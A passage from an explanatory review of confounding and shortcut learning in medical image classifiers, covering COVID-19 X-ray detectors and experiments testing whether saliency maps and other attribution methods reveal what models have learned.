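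The evidence for hidden confounders in these datasets is indirect. Every kind of shift is present, but other changes could also produce this, and the list of plausible confounders came from a language model, GPT-4o. Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, offer a more direct test, based on the fact that a hidden confounder can make separate mechanisms seem to depend on each other. In the scanner example, hospitals with more intensive care patients have both more portable scans and a higher disease rate among the patients who get them. If the scanner caused the disease and nothing else were involved, there would be no reason for these two figures to rise together. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, also use changes in mechanisms to measure confounding. Positive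 results from such tests on the TableShift data would make hidden confounders a more convincing explanation.

The theoretical part of the argument uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. Write Ŷ for the model's prediction and φ for its summary of the inputs. Reddy and colleagues derive a formula that one can arrange as

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)].

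The left side measures how informative the predictions are. On the right, the first term is the information the summary gives about the outcome within each environment, and the second is information in the summary that the final prediction does not use. The two brackets contain the shifts. The first bracket compares how much the summary differs between environments before and after the outcome is known. The second compares how much the outcome differs between environments before and after the summary is known.

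Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracketed terms are zero when a hidden confounder affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y and one of these causes the other, which leaves only the first two terms. They conclude that a model should learn the relationship specific to each environment, whereas methods like IRM look for a single relationship that fits all environments.

The proof has a gap. The two brackets are always equal, by the definition of mutual information. For inputs that cause the outcome, the proof uses inequalities based on the causal graph: the first bracket can't be positive and the second can't be negative, so both must be zero. These inequalities rest on the assumption that the summary and the environment share at least as much information once the outcome is known, because knowing it opens an additional path between them. But open and blocked paths determine only whether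 two variables can depend on each other, not how strongly, and an additional path can partly cancel one that was already open.

The scanner example shows that the brackets can be large. If half the patients come from the original hospital and half from the one after change A, and the summary is the scanner type, then knowing the hospital gives 0.068 bits of information about the disease. It gives only 0.020 bits if one already knows the scanner type. Each bracket is therefore 0.048 bits, almost a third of the 0.158-bit first term. The theorem requires that the input affect the outcome or the outcome affect the input. Neither is true of the scanner and the disease, but adding a tiny effect would barely change these numbers.

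The brackets could still be small in practice, and Reddy and colleagues report that they are close to zero in many of their experiments. However, their published estimates of the shifts are inconsistent. When the raw inputs replace the summary, the two brackets must be equal, but the estimates for the food stamp data give −0.02 bits for the first and −2.09 bits for the second.

A model that has learned a separate relationship for each of five hospitals still needs a way to choose which relationship to apply at a sixth. Prashant and colleagues train a set of sub-models, one for each value of the hidden confounder, and use proxies to estimate which value is likely. This works only if every confounder value in the new environment also appeared in training.

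Proxies must also keep the same relationship to the confounder. Reddy and colleagues argue that adding proxies reduces concept shift, on the assumption that environments differ only in the distribution of the confounder. Change B violates this assumption. The disease rate is 45% before and after the change, so a model with no inputs faces no concept shift, but adding the scanner as an input creates it.

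Some of the results can be explained without hidden confounders. Five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks included effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, and adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new environments every time. A symptom can help predict a disease whether or not anything confounds the two. XGBoost's success may also have several causes. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) attribute part of it to how such methods select inputs and handle missing values, although they also argue for a reason connected with hidden confounders.

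### The reply from defenders of causality

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the tests never compared stable inputs with unstable ones. They re-examined three of the tasks where models using all inputs had the largest advantage over models using only causal inputs. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest concept shifts. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in the health insurance task. Many non-causal inputs had little or no concept shift. Either some of the labels are wrong, or hidden confounders distort the relation between these causes and the outcome.

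This defense makes the theory less useful. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and doubt only that its assumptions hold in data of this kind. They add that causal effects often vary from place to place, as with smaller classes, which improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. If a cause's relation to the outcome can change, a developer who knows which inputs are causes still doesn't know which ones to trust in a new environment.

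Machlanski and colleagues also give a simulation in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for several other inputs, and a and b are fixed. In training, s = 1. If it stays at 1, the model with all inputs predicts better. If it changes to −1, so that the other inputs now point the wrong way, the model with only x does.

Their two cases don't show how large the change must be. If the other inputs average zero and are uncorrelated with x, using them adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², and ignoring them adds one proportional to s². The first is smaller whenever s is above ½, so leaving these inputs out reduces the error only if the link loses more than half its strength. A developer who expects the link to weaken, but not to collapse or reverse, should keep them.

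In the equation, the other inputs affect y as directly as x does. They differ from x only in that their effects change, so the simulation supports using inputs with a stable relationship to y, whether or not they cause y.

One of Nastl and Hardt's tasks shows that, in real data, a cause's relationship to the outcome can change between environments. The task is to predict whether pupils at new schools will answer an exercise correctly on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. It was the only task in which some smaller sets of inputs clearly beat the full set, and all of those sets lacked the input that records which skill the exercise tests. The skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, so a developer who kept only the causes would have kept the one input that did harm. To choose the right inputs, the developer would have needed to know which relationships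 would change at the new schools.

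## How did explanations expose confounders in COVID-19 X-ray detectors?

A developer who can't tell which relationships will change at a new hospital can still try to find out which ones the model uses. Zech and colleagues partly did this for pneumonia. Their network for identifying hospitals was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and the experiment with altered pneumonia rates suggested that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue. The side markers were especially clear signs of the hospital, but most other parts of the image also indicated it, and the experiment could not show which of these cues the pneumonia networks used. Some cues were also easy to overlook. For example, Mount Sinai's archive stored portable X-rays from the emergency department in inverted colours, with air in white, which the researchers noticed only when they went through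 the images by hand.

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. These groups usually published instructions for building a network but not the trained network itself, so DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built their own for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Strictly, their findings are therefore about close copies of the published detectors.

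### Two ways to collect the data

Many published detectors learned from two separate collections of X-rays, one from patients with COVID-19 and one from patients without it. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design. They took 408 positive X-rays of 262 patients from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images cropped largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH.

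They call this near worst-case confounding. The confounder is the collection an image comes from, because the collection determines both the diagnosis and details such as the lettering on the film. Ranking patients by collection alone would give a perfect AUROC of 1, without any information about their lungs.

Most corrections for confounding need some overlap between the collections. Importance weighting could compensate if the GitHub-COVID images included only a few healthy patients, but they include none. Other methods train a model to discard everything that reveals where an image comes from, but here that would also remove everything that separates the sick from the healthy.

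DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a dataset that seemed less prone to confounding. Its 1,596 positive X-rays came from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and its 96,270 negative X-rays came from one hospital in the same region. The same research team published both sets, but the negative X-rays dated from before the pandemic.

Networks trained on the NIH and GitHub-COVID images did very well on new images from those collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. That presumably means half of the AUROC's margin above the chance level of 0.5, so a score near 1 would fall to about 0.75. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported instead that accuracy fell by half, which would be worse because a coin toss already gets half of all cases right. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did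 well on new images of the same kind and badly on the NIH and GitHub-COVID images, so collecting data in a single region had not removed the problem.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report a similar failure in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. A network they trained on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, had an AUROC of 1.00 on new COVIDx images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. They trained another network on data from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system, where positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and the same months. Its AUROC was 0.78 on new Henry Ford images and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. The network with the higher internal score therefore did worse on outside data.

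### Other possible reasons for the drop

A drop in performance doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other possible causes. Because complex networks may be more prone to pick up accidental patterns, the researchers tried an older, simpler network and a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features. The drop was no smaller with either. Their main network also predicted 14 other findings at the same time, so they tried a version with a simpler labelling scheme, but it did no better.

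The label "COVID-19" might also have meant something different in the two datasets. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows visible signs of the disease. The Spanish patients were labelled positive based on a laboratory test, so some may have had lungs that looked normal. A model that had learned the true signs would miss those patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the model's performance still dropped.

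This makes a shortcut the most likely cause, but not a certain one. Papers may print the clearest cases, and an image with faint signs is harder to classify even if a radiologist noticed the signs. The drop in performance also did not show which shortcut the networks had learned.

### Saliency maps

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcut with saliency maps, using a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with other images x′, here COVID-negative images from the training data. The score of pixel i is

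φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ],

where f is the model's output and E is the average over many comparison images x′ and many values of α between 0 and 1. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two images. The method measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in pixel i of the blend, and multiplies this by the difference between the two original images at that pixel.

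For example, suppose a model's output is twice a marker's brightness plus the lungs' whiteness. Both are 1 in the X-ray, while in the comparison images the marker's brightness is 0 and the lungs' whiteness averages 0.4. The marker scores 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, and the lungs score 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6. These scores add up to 2.6, the difference between the model's output for the X-ray (3) and its average output for the comparison images (0.4).

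The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they frequently highlighted the laterality marker, the label that shows which side of the body is which. The marker's style differed between the collections. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations that occurred only in GitHub-COVID. In one positive image, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, and the map for another highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19.

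A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what it used in them. DeGrave and colleagues attributed the highlights on the diaphragm and image edges to differences in how patients were positioned, which is plausible, but the maps can't confirm it. Highlights on the lungs are just as ambiguous, because the scanner also affects the contrast and sharpness of that part of the image.

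Zhang and colleagues tested whether contrast and sharpness could predict the diagnosis. They took 46,894 X-rays of patients without any findings, split them at random and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only contrast. On the Henry Ford data, this network separated patients with and without COVID-19 no better than chance, but on COVIDx it reached an AUROC of 0.81. A network trained the same way for sharpness reached 0.84. A detector trained on COVIDx could therefore do fairly well from image quality alone, and its saliency maps might still highlight the lungs.

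### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

Counterfactual images show how an X-ray would have to change to look as if it belonged to the other class. DeGrave and colleagues made them with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. One generator turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another did the reverse. Training rewarded each generator for images that its discriminator classified as real X-rays of the other class. It also required that converting a negative X-ray to positive and back restore the original image. Without this requirement, a generator could have produced a realistic positive X-ray unrelated to the original.

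The generators made both lungs whiter to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it, which matches what radiologists look for. But they also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The generators learned from the images alone, so these changes show how the collections differ, not what the detectors use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to the detectors, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the detectors used, but the result supports only the weaker claim that the generators altered enough of those features to reverse the prediction. Because the generators made the lungs whiter and changed the markers at the same time, the result also doesn't show how much each change contributed.

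*RoentMod* (2025) presents a newer model for identifying and correcting shortcuts by modifying chest X-rays. Such tests need a control, because a detector could respond to signs that an image is artificial instead of the change the researchers meant to test. Zhang and colleagues' contrast network, for example, separated images made by a generator called RoentGen from real X-rays almost perfectly.

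### Swapping the markers

To isolate the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray and changed nothing else. They measured the effect in log-odds. The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Giving the negative image the positive image's marker raised its log-odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63 with the negative image's marker, dividing the odds by about 280.

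Pasting any patch into an X-ray leaves unnatural edges, which might alone change a network's score. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker. Their p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more.

They similarly tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to appear at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When they moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect.

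These edits are much stronger evidence than a heat map, because they change the suspected cause and measure the effect on the model. But the figures come from one pair of images and one shoulder edit, so they don't show how much markers or position matter in a typical X-ray. A large change in the odds also might not change the diagnosis, since a million-fold increase from one in a billion only brings the odds to one in a thousand.

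Some of the differences were visible without explaining any model. The markers and borders stood out when DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each collection. Anyone who knew how the dataset was assembled could also have predicted that it was confounded. The explanations added evidence that the detectors used these differences, but they did not reveal every shortcut. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which shortcuts remained after researchers removed everything except the lungs from the images.

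It also took many images to see the pattern. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector might seem to behave well if one looks at only a handful of X-rays. Heat maps are little help with single cases at a new hospital, where they hardly improved the detection of individual errors in tests by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

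### Shortcuts that outside tests miss

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. In the worked example with portable scanners, the scanner rule would also be 78% accurate at a second hospital with the same share of intensive care patients and the same scanning habits, so testing there would not reveal the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues found that several shortcuts could carry over in this way. They trained some networks to recognise a patient's sex and others to recognise whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. Both kinds worked well on familiar and outside images. If men made up more of the positive cases in both datasets, a COVID-19 detector could improve its predictions on both by recognising sex. Patients' position also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

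The detectors lost half of their performance on outside data, and some of what remained may come from shortcuts of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance reflects genuine signs of COVID-19. This is likely, but they did not measure it. Their experiments show that a network can recognise sex and the direction of the X-rays, but they don't show that the COVID-19 detectors relied on either. The shoulder edit is evidence that the detectors relied on position, but DeGrave and colleagues did not estimate how much of the performance on outside data this explains.

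A shortcut that works everywhere can still mislead doctors, because they expect an X-ray model to tell them something about the lungs. If its prediction partly reflects the patient's age, a doctor who has already taken age into account will count it twice. DeGrave told the Allen School that such a shortcut isn't wrong in itself but is unexpected and hidden from the doctor. He thought doctors rarely or never used these detectors in clinical practice, since hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Still, he and his colleagues want explanations to be a condition of clinical use.

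### Site cues in newer models

Large public X-ray collections still contain strong site cues. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which of four collections an X-ray came from. Even when they used only images taken from the same direction, the network made almost no mistakes, except that it failed to recognize about 10% of the Stanford images. They also trained seven types of network to detect disease, and most did much worse on collections they weren't trained on. Those trained on NIH images had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.92 on NIH images but between 0.48 and 0.54 on Stanford images, about as good as guessing.

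Performance does not always collapse like this. Chapagai and colleagues also trained a network on NIH images and tested it on Stanford images, and its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They tested against diagnoses that several radiologists had agreed on, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports. Noisy labels may explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

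A network with a good AUROC can still miss most ill patients. Chapagai and colleagues used NIH data to choose the cut-off at which their network raised an alarm. With that cut-off, it detected 42% of the patients with fluid in the lungs at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, but very few of the ill ones scored above the cut-off.

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a large collection that turns each image into a list of numbers. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by finding the ten images most similar to each X-ray according to each model. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten. Their agreement depended more on the source dataset and the direction of the X-rays than on the medical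 findings. The researchers also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly more often than chance. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports a similar weakness in models that read tissue slides.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can carry information about which site an image came from without using it for a diagnosis. According to the review, removing all such information may not always help, because hospitals differ in how common and how severe a disease is as well as in their equipment. In a control experiment on brain scans, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site could be read from an untrained network and from the raw image. Reading the site from a trained model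 therefore doesn't show that training made the site important.

Evidence that newer models rely on such cues is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues found that classifiers built on MedCLIP detected collapsed lungs only slightly better when a chest drain was visible (0.840) than when none was (0.812). The gap was six times as large in the earlier network they cite. But the comparison is unreliable because software labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. Of five images the researchers inspected, three showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

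### Training models to use the lungs

One remedy for detectors that rely on markers and borders is to train them to use the lungs. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with heat maps computed from the classifier during training. An extra network learns to tell these heat maps from outlines of the lungs, and the classifier learns to make its heat maps look like the outlines while still predicting the right disease.

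In a follow-up, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, replaced the extra network with a simple penalty:

max(0, heat outside the lungs − heat inside the lungs).

They added another penalty for predictions that rely much more on one feature (brightness, texture or shape) than on the other two. A standard network's F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases found, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

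This is weak evidence that the network would do better at a new hospital. The training and test images were two halves of one collection drawn from many hospitals and datasets, so any shortcut that links source and diagnosis would work in both halves. The researchers also enlarged the smaller classes with flipped, rotated, brightened or blurred copies before the split. Unless they kept each copy with its original, the test half contained altered versions of training images.

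The penalty is also lenient, since it disappears once half of the heat lies inside the lungs. Even a heat map entirely inside the lungs would not rule out a shortcut, because the contrast and sharpness that set patients with COVID-19 apart in COVIDx are present there as much as anywhere else in the image.

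## Do feature attributions show what a model has learned?

The best-known case for attributions concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and adds them up with learned weights. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which reaches 100% when every horse picture ranks above every picture without a horse, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

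The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and that nobody noticed the tags for years. A photographer who specialised in horses and tagged every picture would be a confounder.

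Lapuschkin and colleagues followed up the heat map by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the car as a horse. They named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

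The prediction that the classifier would miss horses in the real world is probably too pessimistic. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used other features to rank most of them highly. Still, the edits show that it used the tag when there was one.

Other researchers have drawn the same conclusion from a heat map alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a different network on the same collection, found that the watermark in a horse picture scored highly, and took this to confirm a Clever Hans effect. That inference is sound only if a watermark scores highly because the model has learned to rely on it.

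### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how strongly the model's output f responds to a tiny change in pixel i. Gradients of neural networks are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 detectors, but it compares the input with a single image, usually an all-black one, instead of many real X-rays.

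*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which produced the horse heat maps, works backwards from the output. Each neuron j has a score Rⱼ and divides it among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically its activation times the weight of the connection. If a neuron has a score of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. Repeating this down to the pixels divides up the whole output, so the pixel scores add up to the prediction. One variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Another, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

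*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that LRP, like methods that multiply the gradient by the input, has an implicit comparison image. In a simple linear model, LRP gives each pixel a score equal to its weight times its value. A black pixel usually has the value zero, so it gets a score of zero, even if the model depends heavily on it being black. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to networks that play Atari games, the black background would have received no score for this reason, so they used a different rule for the lowest layer.

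### Cats and dogs with a watermark

Clark and colleagues used photographs of dogs and cats, some watermarked with a translucent logo, to test the inference from the horse pictures. AUROC scores showed that networks trained with the logo mostly on dogs relied on it as a shortcut, while networks trained with it on half the photographs of each animal did not. They also trained networks on the same photographs without any logo. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the logo should score much higher in the networks that relied on it.

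The researchers divided the average score of the logo's pixels by the average score of all pixels, ignoring plus and minus signs. A result of 2 means the logo's pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. They compared five attribution methods with a simple edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no information from any network. The table gives the averages for cat pictures with the logo.

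| Method | Trained with logo on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with logo on half of each | Trained without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The logo scored only slightly higher when it had been informative in training than when it had not. It scored highest in networks trained without it, which could not have learned it as a shortcut. In the same cat pictures without the logo, the pixels it would have covered scored between 0.99 and 1.24.

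Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in these scores each factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the logo in the test picture explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been informative or evenly spread in training explained 2% to 3%. When the comparison included networks that had never seen the logo, training explained up to 33%. They conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture. Clark et al. (2024) had already found in *XAI-TRIS* that popular attribution methods often do no better than edge filters or random scores at picking out the features that matter.

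A developer who sees a highlighted watermark in one heat map therefore learns very little about whether the model uses the watermark as a shortcut. But the experiment doesn't show that attributions are independent of the model, because the small difference between informative and uninformative logos was statistically significant for every method. Ignoring the signs of the attributions may also have hidden a larger difference. In a network that uses the logo as a shortcut, the logo should consistently push the prediction towards "dog", whereas in the other networks there is no obvious reason for the logo to push it towards either animal.

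The high scores in networks that had never seen the logo may also be partly correct. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a logo, so the logo did affect their predictions. An attribution that highlights the logo could correctly show what influenced the output, even though the network had learned nothing about logos.

Salience also does not fully explain the horse study. Both models received images with the tag, but only the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted it. The network's map came from LRP-αβ with the same settings that Clark and colleagues used. Their logo covered 12% of the image's pixels, making it much more prominent than the small tag. Their networks were also small and trained from scratch, whereas the horse network was pretrained on a much larger dataset. Clark and colleagues tested only one network design for each task, so it is unclear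 how far their result extends to other models.

### The same picture with inverted colours

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, the logo now lowered the score of the pixels it covered. Integrated Gradients gave the same result, except in networks trained without the logo, where it showed no clear change. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the logo still raised the score, so the two versions of LRP gave opposite results for the same networks.

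This can happen with Integrated Gradients because it multiplies a pixel's effect by the difference between the pixel's value and a comparison value, usually zero. Suppose a model's output is 2x, where x is the brightness of one pixel, and the pixel is white (x = 1). With a comparison value of zero, the pixel scores 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. On the reversed scale, white is 0, and the same model is written as 2 − 2x, where x is now the reversed value. The pixel then scores −2 × (0 − 0) = 0, although neither the picture nor the prediction has changed.

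Comparing with real images avoids this problem. If the pixel's average brightness in the comparison images is 0.4, its score on the normal scale is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. On the reversed scale the average is 0.6, and the score is again −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2. The maps in the COVID-19 study should therefore not depend on the colour scale in this way. However, a bright marker missing from most comparison images can still stand out.

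In their second experiment, with darkened animals and brightened vehicles, Clark and colleagues measured how much importance each method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, regardless of what the networks had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only when lightness had been informative in training, as an attribution method should. It did not do this for the logo, however, so simply switching to Deconvolution would not solve the problem.

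### Inputs that help without being informative

Even a perfect account of what influences a prediction can be misleading, because a good model may need inputs that have no connection with the outcome. Suppose a baker wants to know how much flour is in a bowl. The scale shows the flour and the bowl together, and the baker also knows the weight of the empty bowl:

flour = reading − bowl.

The bowl's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, since heavy bowls are no fuller than light ones. But the best model gives it a coefficient of −1, as large in magnitude as the coefficient of the reading. The bowl's weight is a *suppressor*, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but removes noise from another input. If the weights of the flour and the bowl are independent and have equal variance, a straight line fitted to the reading alone explains only half of the variance in the flour, while a model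 that also subtracts the bowl's weight explains all of it.

Attribution methods give the bowl a high score. The gradient is 1 for the reading and −1 for the bowl, so the two are equally important by that measure. Suppose the average is 200 g of flour in a 400 g bowl, and today's bowl weighs 700 g and holds 200 g of flour. Compared with the average, the reading scores 900 − 600 = +300 and the bowl scores −(700 − 400) = −300. Both look important, although the amount of flour is average.

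*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this in causal terms. The weights of the flour and the bowl are unrelated, but both affect the reading. Among bowls that give a reading of 900 g, the heavier ones must contain less flour, so knowing the reading links the two weights. Correcting for seat belts created a link between smoking and healthy living in the same way.

A translucent watermark over a cat's ear in a photograph can be a suppressor, because a network can detect the ear better if it accounts for the watermark. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives another example, background pixels that reveal the lighting. A developer who sees either feature highlighted might conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut and force the model to ignore it, which would make the predictions worse.

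Suppressors are probably not the reason for the high scores in the watermark experiment. Only networks trained with the logo could have learned to subtract it, but the logo scored highest in networks trained without it. Suppressors are a separate problem, which a standard test of attribution methods makes worse. The test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the model's performance falls. Removing the bowl's weight ruins the flour prediction, so a method does better on this test if it highlights the bowl.

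Highlighting the bowl is correct if the developer wants to know which inputs affect the prediction, but misleading if the developer wants to know which inputs are associated with the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that current explanation methods are unfit for quality control, and that researchers should define what a correct explanation is for a given purpose before they design a method.

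Suppressors can also fail in a new environment. If the baker buys a scale that automatically subtracts the bowl's weight, the old formula will subtract it a second time.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the studies so far, the researchers knew about the watermark or could see it, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help in that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. In each case, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or a pair of stripes, or by blurring the background.

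To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same alteration to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class with the shortcut, and as clean if none of the three alterations made 10% or more of the pictures switch to any one class.

They tested three families of explanation: feature attribution, concept activation, and training point ranking. Concept activation measures how a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". The user collects pictures that show the tag, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them from other pictures, and measures how the output changes as the activity moves in that direction. Training point ranking estimates which training pictures most influenced a prediction.

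The researchers compared each attribution heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The similarity is 1 for identical heat maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for pictures with a tag.

| Method | Bone age, flawed network | Bone age, clean network | Dog breeds, flawed network | Dog breeds, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
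| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of clean networks were even closer to the ideal map than those of flawed ones. This fits the finding of Clark and colleagues, who used different networks, pictures and artefacts, that attributions favour whatever stands out. Attributions mostly missed the blurred-background shortcut, for which the maps of flawed networks had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map.

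Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for them specifically. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, the results looked similar for flawed and clean networks. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to get around this limit, since they search a model's internal activity for features without needing concepts to be named in advance. Training point ranking could reveal all three shortcuts, but only to someone who chose a test picture containing the shortcut and noticed it again in the top-ranked training pictures.

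The researchers also conclude that attributions do not reveal a shortcut when the user has only pictures without it, but the evidence for this is less clear. On untagged pictures, the maps of flawed and clean networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. As a rule of thumb, the researchers consider a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, so the maps did differ. But two clean networks might also produce different maps, and a developer with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with.

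Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | No warning, clean model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, clean model | Warning, flawed model |
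|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

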